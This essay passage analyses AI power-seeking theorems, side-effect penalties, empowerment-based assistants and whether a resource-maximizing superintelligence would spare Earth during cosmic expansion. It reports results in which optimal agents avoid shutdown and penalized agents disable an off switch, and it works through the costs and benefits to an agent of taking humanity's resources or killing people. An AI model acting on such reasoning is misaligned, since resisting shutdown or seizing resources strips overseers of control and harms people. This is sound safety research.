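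Exploration can also require control directly. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) considers an agent that can see something perfectly only under certain conditions, such as a cave below the reef that it can see only when a lamp lights it. If those conditions never arise on their own, an agent that removes all its uncertainty must have some power to bring them about. The paper distinguishes this control from writing directly to one's own sensors, which gives poor evidence about the world. An agent that only counted observations could raise its empowerment by showing pictures to its own camera.

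### Why most goals favour open options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what a perfectly rational agent will tend to do if we don't know what it wants. It defines an agent's power in a state as how well the agent could do from there on average, as in Turner's work on delayed goals, but leaves out the reward for the current state. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can move immediately to any of k states and stay there has a power of k/(k + 1), the expected value of the highest reward among them. Its power is 0.5 in the pit, 0.889 in the room with 8 places and 0.941 with both rooms.

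They then prove that optimal agents tend to choose the larger set of options. Suppose a road to the left ends at A, while a road to the right lets the agent choose between B and C and stay there. A patient agent goes wherever the best ending is. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways, and the best ending is on the right in four of them. Whenever the best ending is on the left, swapping the rewards of A and B puts it on the right. So whichever three numbers we start with, at least as many arrangements favour going right as going left.

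The proof requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that some swap of states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. Having more states on the right doesn't guarantee this symmetry. If the agent had to keep moving back and forth between B and C, it would get the average of their rewards, and nothing on the right would correspond to staying at A forever. The left would then be better in two of the six cases, worse in two and tied in two. The agent must also have no other way into either region, because otherwise its first step would barely limit what it could do later.

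Few real environments are this symmetrical. For agents that care only about long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues prove a version of the result that compares only where the agent could end up. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, while an agent that keeps running can end up in many others, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In *Pac-Man*, a player caught by a ghost gets one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes.

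In some environments, seeking power isn't optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one road leads to three endings, and a more direct road leads to two of the same three. The first road gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but two times out of three the best ending is on the direct road, so the agent should take the direct road in those cases.

They also adjust the measure for agents that don't yet know their surroundings. Suppose there are five possible endings. An agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the endings has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. Learning therefore increases power, which gives an agent with almost any goal a reason to explore. Something the agent can't yet use adds nothing to its adjusted power, so a lagoon full of unknown chemistry adds little until the agent has learned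 to do something with it.

### Saving and taking

Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. They suggest that optimal agents tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would strictly reduce their later options. In the same paper, they conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

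An agent with 7 units of steel can divide them between clips and staples in 8 ways. If it ruins 4 units, it has 4 ways left. If it takes 8 units from a neighbour, it has 16. The 16 options include a copy of the 8, just as the 8 include a copy of the 4, so an agent with a reason to protect its steel has the same kind of reason to take the neighbour's. The comparison doesn't account for where the steel came from or what the neighbour can still make.

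The two reasons can differ in strength. With random rewards between 0 and 1, going from 8 options to 4 lowers the agent's power by 0.089, while going from 8 to 16 raises it by only 0.052. An agent with 1,000 options would gain just 0.0005 from doubling them. If resources only added options, a powerful agent would therefore have little reason to interfere with others. But a paperclip maker's reward rises with the amount of steel it has, as Omohundro assumes in arguing for an acquisition drive, so the thousandth tonne is as useful to it as the first.

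The conjecture about other agents remains unproved, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. The neighbour may give up the steel for little in return, fight for it or offer something better in exchange. The theorem accounts for these responses only if the model includes them.

### Objections to the theorems

Gallow doubts that having more options is always useful. More options take longer to consider, and an agent with many more than its neighbours may provoke resentment and competition. He also points out that much depends on the agent's goal. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by improving itself or hoarding resources. For agents with randomly drawn desires, he does find a tendency to keep choices open and another to leave less to chance. The second tendency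 could be a reason to lock a neighbour away from the switch, or equally a reason to avoid a risky fight with him.

According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce the agent's own options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. This is one of the few arguments from options that favours people directly. It works only if interacting with people lets the agent reach outcomes it couldn't reach alone, and a small captive population might be enough for most of those outcomes.

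Thorstad himself first objects that Turner and colleagues' results concern avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without wanting to disempower humanity. He adds that their definition of power doesn't involve power over anyone. An agent that wants to save whales seeks power in this sense when it tries to be in a good position to save them.

He then challenges the theorem with an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, in each of which the agent counts sheep in a slightly different way. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If Dreamland has a million states and the world outside has 8, and rewards are assigned at random, the best state will be in Dreamland 1,000,000 times out of 1,000,008. The theorem then implies that most agents will choose to go there, which would easily solve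 the problem of shutting them down. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, we concede that the number of states is little help in predicting what an agent will do.

The second reply seems right, and it also weakens the case for the reef. A living reef has an enormous number of states in a model that records every fish, but two in a model that records only whether the coral is alive. The theorem doesn't specify which model to use. Most of the reef's states make no difference to the number of paperclips, so a paperclip maker would treat them the way Thorstad expects an agent to treat the sheep.

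Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. If someone would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, we can write down the opposite preference by swapping two numbers, but that doesn't mean the person avoided it by luck. Similarly, training may make some reward functions far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

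Turner later extended the results from perfect optimizers to any decision-making procedure that a designer can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its settings. He found that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. This answers the objection that real systems are never optimal, but only partly answers Thorstad's, because power-seeking settings may be common among all possible settings and still be rare among the ones developers end up with.

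In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney defends the core of the idea in a more general setting, but adds that if power means something useful for most goals, we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare an AI that wants power to a state, which can seek power without wiping out rival states, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live there.

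### Penalizing losses

Designers could try to keep only the cautious half of this behaviour by penalizing an agent for closing options without rewarding it for opening new ones. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts β × d from the agent's reward at each step, where d measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty should stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but still let it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

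The simplest choice for d is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline. This reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability looks at every state instead. It is the average, over all states s, of

max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0).

A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has 8 possible states. At the start the agent can reach all of them. Once it breaks a vase, it can never reach the 4 states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 4/8. After it breaks all three, the penalty is 7/8. The measure also penalizes breaking the wall but not using a key that the agent already has. Breaking the wall rules out 8 of the 32 possible states, those in which the wall stands and the agent is at home, while using the key rules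 out none.

But the penalty shrinks with each vase, from 1/2 for the first to 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third. In a world with a thousand reefs, an agent that had already killed ten would face a total penalty of less than 0.001 for killing the other 990. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

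The baseline used to judge an agent's effects matters as much as the measure. The researchers tested several baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a restaurant conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it, because eating is irreversible. The researchers call this interference. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the beginning, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt can collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since that would have happened without it. The best results came from comparing the projected future after each action with the projected future after doing nothing at that moment.

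Krakovna and colleagues don't use empowerment because an agent that maximized it would avoid irreversible damage but would also interfere, for the same reason that it would take the sushi. Penalizing only drops in empowerment doesn't work either, because a new option can make up for a lost one. If the agent took the sushi off the belt and put a vase in its place, the vase would break, but the agent's empowerment could stay the same. Similarly, an agent could replace a reef with a harbour without penalty if the harbour offered it just as many states.

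Relative reachability has no such loophole, but it still measures what the agent can bring about. If the agent locks a neighbour in and keeps the key, the undiscounted version gives no penalty because the agent can let him out at any time, however long he actually stays there.

An agent can also gain power without closing any of its own options. In a test with an off switch, agents penalized only for reducing what they could achieve disabled the switch when the penalty compared their situation with having done nothing from the start. Agents penalized for any change in what they could achieve, including gains, did not disable it.

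Turner's attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes each action for changing how well the agent could pursue them. In its usual form, it penalizes gains as well as losses. In the earlier example with random rewards, the penalty would be 0.052 × β for gaining access to the second room and 0.089 × β for losing half of the first. The method works even when the designers choose the extra goals at random, which surprised its inventors. Turner reports that it also works in complex worlds based on the Game of Life, without hurting performance on the main task. However, it also penalizes useful changes, which Krakovna and colleagues note may keep the agent from improving anything.

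### Leaving room for the next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They give the agent an extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown next task, which is to reach a state drawn at random from all those it could be asked to reach. If it breaks a vase now, it can't put flowers in it later. The agent in Turner's work on delayed goals was cautious while it waited for an instruction. Here the designers build the same caution into an agent that already has a task.

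By itself, this reward also encourages interference. An agent that might later be given a task involving a person's lunch has a reason to take the lunch away before the person eats it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed a default course, such as doing nothing, from the start. When nothing happens by chance, the agent's credit for each possible task is the smaller of what it and the copy could each earn.

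Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the copy would need 5 steps to finish a task, which makes the task worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If the agent arranges things so that it needs only 3 steps, it still gets 0.59. If it makes the task harder, so that it needs 8 steps, it gets 0.43. If the task would have been impossible by default, because the person would have eaten the lunch, the agent gets nothing for making it possible. A proof limited to worlds without chance shows that no behaviour earns more of this extra reward than the default does, so in those worlds the agent has no incentive to interfere.

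The paper also revises the 2018 advice. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If designers compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing would also leave the vase broken, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Designers can solve this by comparing the agent with a copy that never left the house.

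This approach comes closest to a rule that would protect a reef without giving the agent a reason to seize it. The agent has a reason to preserve the reef because a later task might need living coral, but it gets no credit for options it gains by taking control. However, if the reef would have died by default, the agent loses nothing by grinding it up. The default of doing nothing can also be disastrous. A robot driver that did nothing on a winding road would crash and spill any coffee in the car, so the stepwise baseline would not penalize it for spilling the coffee while driving.

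It is also difficult to set the weight on future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues set it as high as they can while still letting the agent complete its current task. An agent that makes as many paperclips as possible never completes its task, so this rule doesn't determine a weight. If the designers pick a number instead, the relative reachability penalty for a single step is at most β, and converting a reef will be worthwhile whenever it yields more than that.

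The agents in the 2018 experiments could also learn which actions were irreversible by trying them, because they trained over thousands of episodes and the box was back in place at the start of each one. Without such resets, an agent would need to know an action's consequences before trying it.

### Keeping other people's options open

If empowerment is a problem because the agent counts only its own options, designers could have it count someone else's instead. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that empowerment could replace Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. Turner and colleagues summarize experiments in which a game agent that minimized a person's empowerment behaved like an enemy, while agents that maximized it were helpful. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants. For example, it would spare a reef that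 the person could visit, even if it didn't know whether they wanted to.

The next problem is the effect on other people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal that moved whenever they reached it. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability, and counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

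| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants hurt the bystander in several ways. Some blocked a path with boxes or stood on the bystander's goal. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, so the assistant never freed him. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander whenever he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated his movements as noise. Assistants that maximized empowerment had less reason to freeze him, because their estimates already assumed that he would move at random.

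If any drop counts as disempowerment, an assistant that differed from a random one only by luck would seem to disempower the bystander in about half the layouts. Rates of 43% or 56% are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, and 27% suggests that the bystander usually did no worse. The 96% rate is hard to attribute to luck. The assistants in the bottom row all had the same powers, so extra capability can be harmless with one objective and very harmful with another.

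Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

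Even with only one person to help, more empowerment may not be what the person needs. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare it with a measure that Heitzig developed with Potham. For each goal g on a list of goals the person might have, let C(g) be the probability that they would achieve it if they tried, discounted for delay if necessary. The person's power is then

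log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all the goals,

where Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1, so that reliable success counts for more. With ζ = 2, one certain goal contributes 1 to the sum, while two goals with even chances contribute only 0.25 each.

Suppose a person might want any of four dishes, and an assistant can give them one of three control panels. The first has four buttons, and each brings the dish on its label. The second always brings the same dish but lets the person set ten lamps they don't care about. The third looks like the first, but every button brings the wrong dish.

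| Panel | Empowerment | What an observer learns about the person's goal | Human power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working buttons | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 |
| One dish and ten lamps | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Four miswired buttons | 2 bits | 2 bits | minus infinity |

An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the lamps. One that tried to make the person's goals as visible as possible couldn't tell the working buttons from the miswired ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high enough score on human power guarantees a minimum on the other two measures, but high scores on those two don't guarantee a minimum on human power. In simulated random worlds, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

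Human power is the most promising of these measures for someone who wants to visit a reef, because it counts goals people might have. But it adds those goals together, so gaining one can make up for losing another, as the vase did for the sushi. The assistant could raise the person's score by replacing the reef with an aquarium and a water slide. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective on its own, and they point to further work on how an assistant can game the choice of goals on the list. If nobody had listed swimming over living coral, the assistant could destroy the reef without lowering anyone's score.

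## Exploration with the resources of the reachable universe

An agent with only one lagoon gives up a lot by sparing the reef in it. An agent that could send machines to other galaxies would give up almost nothing, because the whole Earth would be a tiny part of its resources. It would also gain more from any discovery, since the number of trials worth making grows with the resources available. Both facts seem to favour sparing the reef, but the agent would first have to acquire those resources, starting from the Earth.

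### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how people could settle every galaxy within reach without breaking any known law of physics. In this plan, machines powered at first by one square kilometre of solar panels dig up Mercury and launch the material into orbit, where other machines turn it into mirrors and solar collectors. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. If it takes five years to turn material into working collectors, Mercury is gone after about 31 years and a swarm of collectors, called a Dyson swarm, surrounds the Sun.

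The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes straight at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself using asteroid rock, and most also carry a braking rocket. The copies build a new swarm and send probes to the surrounding stars, so two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star in that galaxy. The braking rocket limits how fast a probe can travel, and so how many galaxies are reachable before the expansion of the universe carries them away.

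| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

These figures allow for spare probes, because hitting a dust grain at such speeds could destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust one of the plan's weakest points. If there were ten times as much large dust as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

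The plan dismantles Mercury, which has no ecosystems to destroy. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would block the Earth's sunlight, but this would hardly matter if it lasted only for the six hours the launch requires. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would lengthen those six hours by about ten millionths of a second. The Earth is in more danger from what the agent does with the swarm after the launch, and from how much it hurries beforehand.

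### What a year's delay costs

The best-known argument for settling space quickly concerns people rather than the goals of a maximizing agent. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for each second of delay in settling it. If the people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

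Bostrom nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny share of what they could support. He calculates that cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which implies that each year of delay loses at most about a billionth of the total.

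A paperclip maker could reason the same way. Each year of delay would lose it an enormous number of paperclips, but a thousand years of careful study would reduce its eventual output by only about a millionth. The delay would be worthwhile if the study improved its final design by more than that, or prevented a mistake that it would otherwise copy across four billion galaxies.

It would also have reason to work on its engines before launching. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that a probe launched d years later still arrives first if

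distance × (1/old speed − 1/new speed) > d.

On a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, an agent makes up for a year spent on research before departure if the research raises its speed by about one part in a billion. A very large stock of resources to reach therefore gives an agent reason to explore at home first. Its experiments would use materials from its own solar system, though not necessarily from the Earth.

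An agent that expected competition would have less time. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilization might send probes everywhere to stop others from doing so, even if it had no use for the galaxies. Each civilization might be content to leave the universe empty but might not trust the others to do the same. "Police probes" could sit quietly in each galaxy and prevent anyone else from building there.

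### Waiting until the universe is colder

An agent could also secure its resources quickly and use them much later. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose this to explain why we see no aliens. Old civilizations may be aestivating, which means sleeping through a period that is too warm.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle. A computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Deep space is now at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, it will cool to a final temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. The same energy would then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits, so the mass of the Earth alone could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if it were used as fuel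 today.

Unlike the agent that lost nothing by delay, this agent has a reason to stop waiting, because the universe eventually reaches a final temperature. In practice it might start before then. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that after about 270 billion years, quantum effects rather than heat would limit how reliably a computer stores information. By then, erasing information would take about 300 million times less energy than it does now.

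Sleeping civilizations would have little need to enclose the Sun, because it will lose less than a thousandth of its mass as light over its whole life. An agent that cared about every tonne might still want to save that mass, which is more than 200 times the mass of the Earth. The reef also wouldn't last while the agent slept, because the Sun has only about five billion years left. An agent that wanted to study living coral after a trillion years would have to keep it alive somewhere else or freeze it.

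Sandberg and colleagues also assume that advanced civilizations have mainly "seen it all" and would gain little information by staying awake, though automatic probes might keep looking around. An agent that still had important questions about living things would have to study them while they were alive.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that an agent doesn't have to send its waste heat into deep space. Computing uses up order, such as the temperature difference between a hot tank of gas and a cold one, and today's universe is full of such differences. An engine running between the tanks can power the erasure of bits, putting the waste heat into the colder tank, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the tanks are from that point, so the agent gains nothing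 by waiting for the sky to cool.

Waiting pays only when the agent has used up all the differences within the matter it controls and has only the contrast with the sky left. Suppose its remaining matter is ten times as hot as the sky. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, using the contrast now would yield

10 − 1 − ln 10 = 6.7

units of erasure. If the agent waited until the sky was a hundred times colder, it would get 992. Even then it could avoid waiting for as long as it could find more matter, by building insulated boxes, trapping some of today's radiation in them and using them as new tanks.

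Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to sleep until it has taken control of all the matter within reach and used it up. The cooling sky is an extra reason to take control of matter, even cold, inert matter that would otherwise be worthless. They say the same reasoning applies to a civilization that wants to arrange matter in patterns, as a paperclip maker does.

The two sides disagree about when an agent should use its resources but not about when it should acquire them. The sleepers expand first. They also leave machines awake to stop anyone from doing things that waste what they have claimed, such as launching self-copying probes. If a sleeping agent owned our galaxy, the reef might be safe for now, but people wouldn't be free to leave.

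### Zoos and nature reserves

Other explanations for the empty sky suppose that aliens are protecting us. *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), by John Ball, suggests that intelligent life may be almost everywhere but has set us aside in a wilderness area or zoo. Ball predicts that we will never find the zookeepers, because they don't want us to and have the technology to make sure of it (quoted in Nielsen, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015).

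In his interdict hypothesis of 1987, Martyn Fogg imagined that the first civilizations had filled the galaxy before the Earth formed. In his scenario, once they stopped expanding, they agreed to leave living planets alone because they already had plenty of material and valued new information more.

John Smart makes a similar argument about diversity. His 2012 transcension hypothesis predicts that advanced civilizations turn inward, towards denser and more efficient computers, instead of spreading across space. He expects them to avoid contacting younger civilizations, because contact would make those civilizations develop along the same lines and leave less variety to learn from. Turning inward doesn't rule out expansion, though. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that a civilization could do most of its computing at home and still send probes and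 archives that need few resources to nearby stars.

Fogg and the aestivation hypothesis of Sandberg and colleagues both start with ancient civilizations that have little left to learn. Fogg expects these civilizations to treasure whatever is still new, while Sandberg and colleagues expect them to sleep, because the two accounts assume different values. An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake would treasure the last sources of surprise, but a paperclip maker would probably have little use for them.

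The Earth's chance of being kept also depends on the number of living worlds. If one star in a billion had an inhabited planet, our galaxy would have about 250 of them, and the four billion galaxies within reach would have about a trillion. Because living worlds would partly repeat one another, a collector might keep a million of them and use the rest for something else. An average inhabited planet would then have a one in a million chance of being kept. The Earth would have a better chance if the collector began there, or if life was so rare that there was little else to collect.

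A zoo also needs every visitor to obey the rules. If a hundred civilizations each independently had a 95% chance of leaving the Earth alone, the chance that all of them did would be only 0.6%. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that a single early civilization could fill the region with probes that enforce its decision, so the others wouldn't have to agree. That civilization would have taken control of everything around the zoo, and Sandberg and colleagues note that it would eventually have to limit the technology of the zoo's inhabitants or admit them to its own society.

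The silence is poor evidence for any of this, because an empty galaxy would look the same. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) discusses a paper by Crawford and Schulze-Makuch on whether the silence is "down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing".

### Races between colonizers

If nobody enforces such rules, colonizers may have to compete. Hanson (2008) says that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or treat them gently depends on how strongly they coordinate. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out what would happen with very little coordination.

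In his model, colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Whoever arrives first gets the oasis. The colonists want different things, but the ones at the frontier are by definition descended from those who moved fastest. If colonists at the frontier could multiply while keeping pace with it, some of their descendants could give up a little of that growth to move faster and become the new frontier. This continues until no growth is left to give up, so that on average only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to settle another.

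Frontier colonists would still have reason to explore, but only in a few directions. Doubling a seed's ability to survive collisions could be worth as much as launching a million times as many seeds, so they would work hard on making seeds tougher. They would not spend time on a slow study of coral unless it helped them do that.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonists use resources that support rapid growth, then rush on, leaving some oases untouched. Hanson suggests that our solar system could be one of them. In this model, the Earth may survive because exploiting it would take too long, not because of what it contains, and a slower wave of colonists could still exploit it later.

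Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that this kind of selection would have much effect. Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations, while Armstrong and Sandberg's probes go straight to their destinations. There might be only two steps between the original civilization and its furthest colony, so the founders' values would have little time to change.

The length of the hops also affects how far colonists fall behind their rivals if they stop to study living worlds. Suppose settlers travel ten light-years at half the speed of light and then spend thirty years building before the next launch, so that each hop takes fifty years. If they also spent a century studying each living world, a hop would take 150 years. Rivals who didn't study anything would spread three times as fast and could fill 27 times as much space in the same time. On a hop of a billion light-years at the same speed, a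 century of study would lengthen the journey by one part in 20 million.

Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog, describes two neighbouring civilizations, the Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts, who care only about expanding, and considers how much of the universe the Locusts would capture or burn. The Locusts might take nearly everything if colonization happens in short hops. If the hops are long, the Eudaimonians would lose very little by pausing to explore, and they could launch their probes first and study afterwards.

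Sandberg likewise finds that a very fast expansion takes little energy compared with what it gains. But he also finds that when two groups with equal technology start from the same place, the one with more resources wins unless the other surprises it. A group that takes over nearby material before leaving can overtake one that left earlier. An agent with a rival in its own solar system might therefore take the Earth's resources at the start, even if it would not need them later.

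### The price of sparing the Earth

The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light and has about 3 millionths of the Sun's mass. An agent that planned to use only the Sun would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone, and an agent that expected to use everything within reach would give up a far smaller share of its resources. The table uses Sandberg and colleagues' estimate that probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach about 2 × 10⁵² kilograms of matter, including dark matter. The assumed loss from delay is a billionth of the total per year.

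| What the agent might lose by sparing the Earth | Share of everything within reach |
|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The Earth's matter | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| One second of delay | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| One year of delay | 10⁻⁹ |
| A one in a million chance of losing half of everything to a rival | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

On these figures, delaying the launch by a ten-billionth of a second would lose an agent more than the Earth's matter is worth. The agent would have almost no reason to come back for that matter after the launch, but good reason to use it beforehand if doing so brought the launch forward even slightly.

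The information in living things could easily be worth more than their matter. If studying them had a one in a million chance of improving the agent's products by one part in 10²⁰, it would be worth about 30 times as much as all the rock in the Earth. It wouldn't be worth delaying the agent's probes by a second, but the agent could launch them first and then study the reef, sending them any useful discovery by radio. The reef would therefore be in most danger in the first few decades. If it survived that period, even a slight chance of learning something from it might outweigh the value of its matter, unless a sample or a record would be just as useful.

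Waste heat could make those decades deadly even if the agent took nothing from the reef. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power. If machines on the Earth's surface started at that level and doubled their use every year, they would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun after about 13 years. The planet would warm by roughly 50 °C. To keep the reef alive, the agent would have to move its industry into space well before then, which might slow it down.

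If a swarm around the Sun gave off its waste heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would still receive roughly as much energy as before, but as infrared radiation, which plants can't grow on. To keep plants alive, the agent would have to leave a gap in the swarm or send some visible light to Earth.

The last row of the table covers the risk from people. If the agent left them alone and they had a one in a million chance of building a rival that took half the universe, the expected loss would be far greater than the value of the Earth's matter. Killing everyone would remove that risk, but so would guarding them, and a guard station that used as much power as a large city would use almost none of the agent's resources. The risk would also fall with time, because once the agent's probes were well on their way, a new rival on the Earth would find most of the universe already taken.

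### Why a tiny price may still be too high

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, grants that a superintelligence would give up very little by leaving us our sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could afford it, but he would say no because he has no reason to spend the money on this in particular. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on.

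We might offer to pay a superintelligence for sunlight, but it could probably make more of what it wants from that sunlight than we could make for it. Horses could still work after people invented cars, but their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate. The economic theorem of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky argues that it assumes both countries will go on existing.

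The argument assumes that at least one agent will want all the sunlight, though many might be satisfied with much less. Yudkowsky answers that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another, and some agent would eventually want more. This is a good reason not to rely on every AI being modest, but an early agent with limited wants might still prevent others from building a greedy one.

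Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from how few resources an AI would have to give up to spare us. He argues that an AI that cared even slightly about people would find it worth doing. Others hope that a superintelligence would keep the Earth's ecosystems as a kind of museum. These replies can be consistent with Yudkowsky's point that an AI wouldn't come to care about us just because sparing us takes few resources. They claim that an AI that already cared a little might spare us because it would have to give up so little.

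How much an agent must care before it leaves the Earth alone depends on what it cares about. Yudkowsky calculates that keeping everyone's body running, at 100 watts each, would take 800 gigawatts, about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An agent that cared slightly about keeping people alive could house them in a small habitat and take the rest of the planet. Similarly, an agent that cared slightly about coral could keep some in an aquarium. An agent would leave the Earth as it is only if it valued the planet's current state, or what people there want, more than the extra resources it would give up.

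Wanting variety might not be enough either. Bostrom notes that diversity may be one component of what is good, and that producing more of it may become harder as a population grows. If the value the agent got from the rest of its goal kept growing in proportion to the resources it used, it would eventually devote most of its resources to that part. It might still set aside a small share for variety, but it could use that share to make anything it hadn't made before.

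### Records for sale

An agent that has no use for people might still sell records of them to someone who does. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that keeps records of the people it has killed and sends out probes to harvest the stars. Far away, the probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes, perhaps in a zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most plausible way for humanity to go on living after a superintelligence takes over, but they don't regard it as a happy ending.

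Storing such records would take little material. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom could store 5 × 10²² bits per gram, and that 100 terabytes would describe the connections in one brain. At that density, a description of everyone alive would weigh about 130 grams. Scanning the brains would be much harder than storing the results, but an agent that saw any chance of a sale would have little reason not to try.

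The aliens might not be able to take the records by force. Sandberg and colleagues expect two mature civilizations that meet at the edges of their territories to be about equally strong, and either could destroy its own resources to make an invasion pointless. That makes an exchange more likely. But a record isn't ideal to sell, because the buyer can copy it and resell it, and may have no way to tell a true history of the Earth from one the seller made up.

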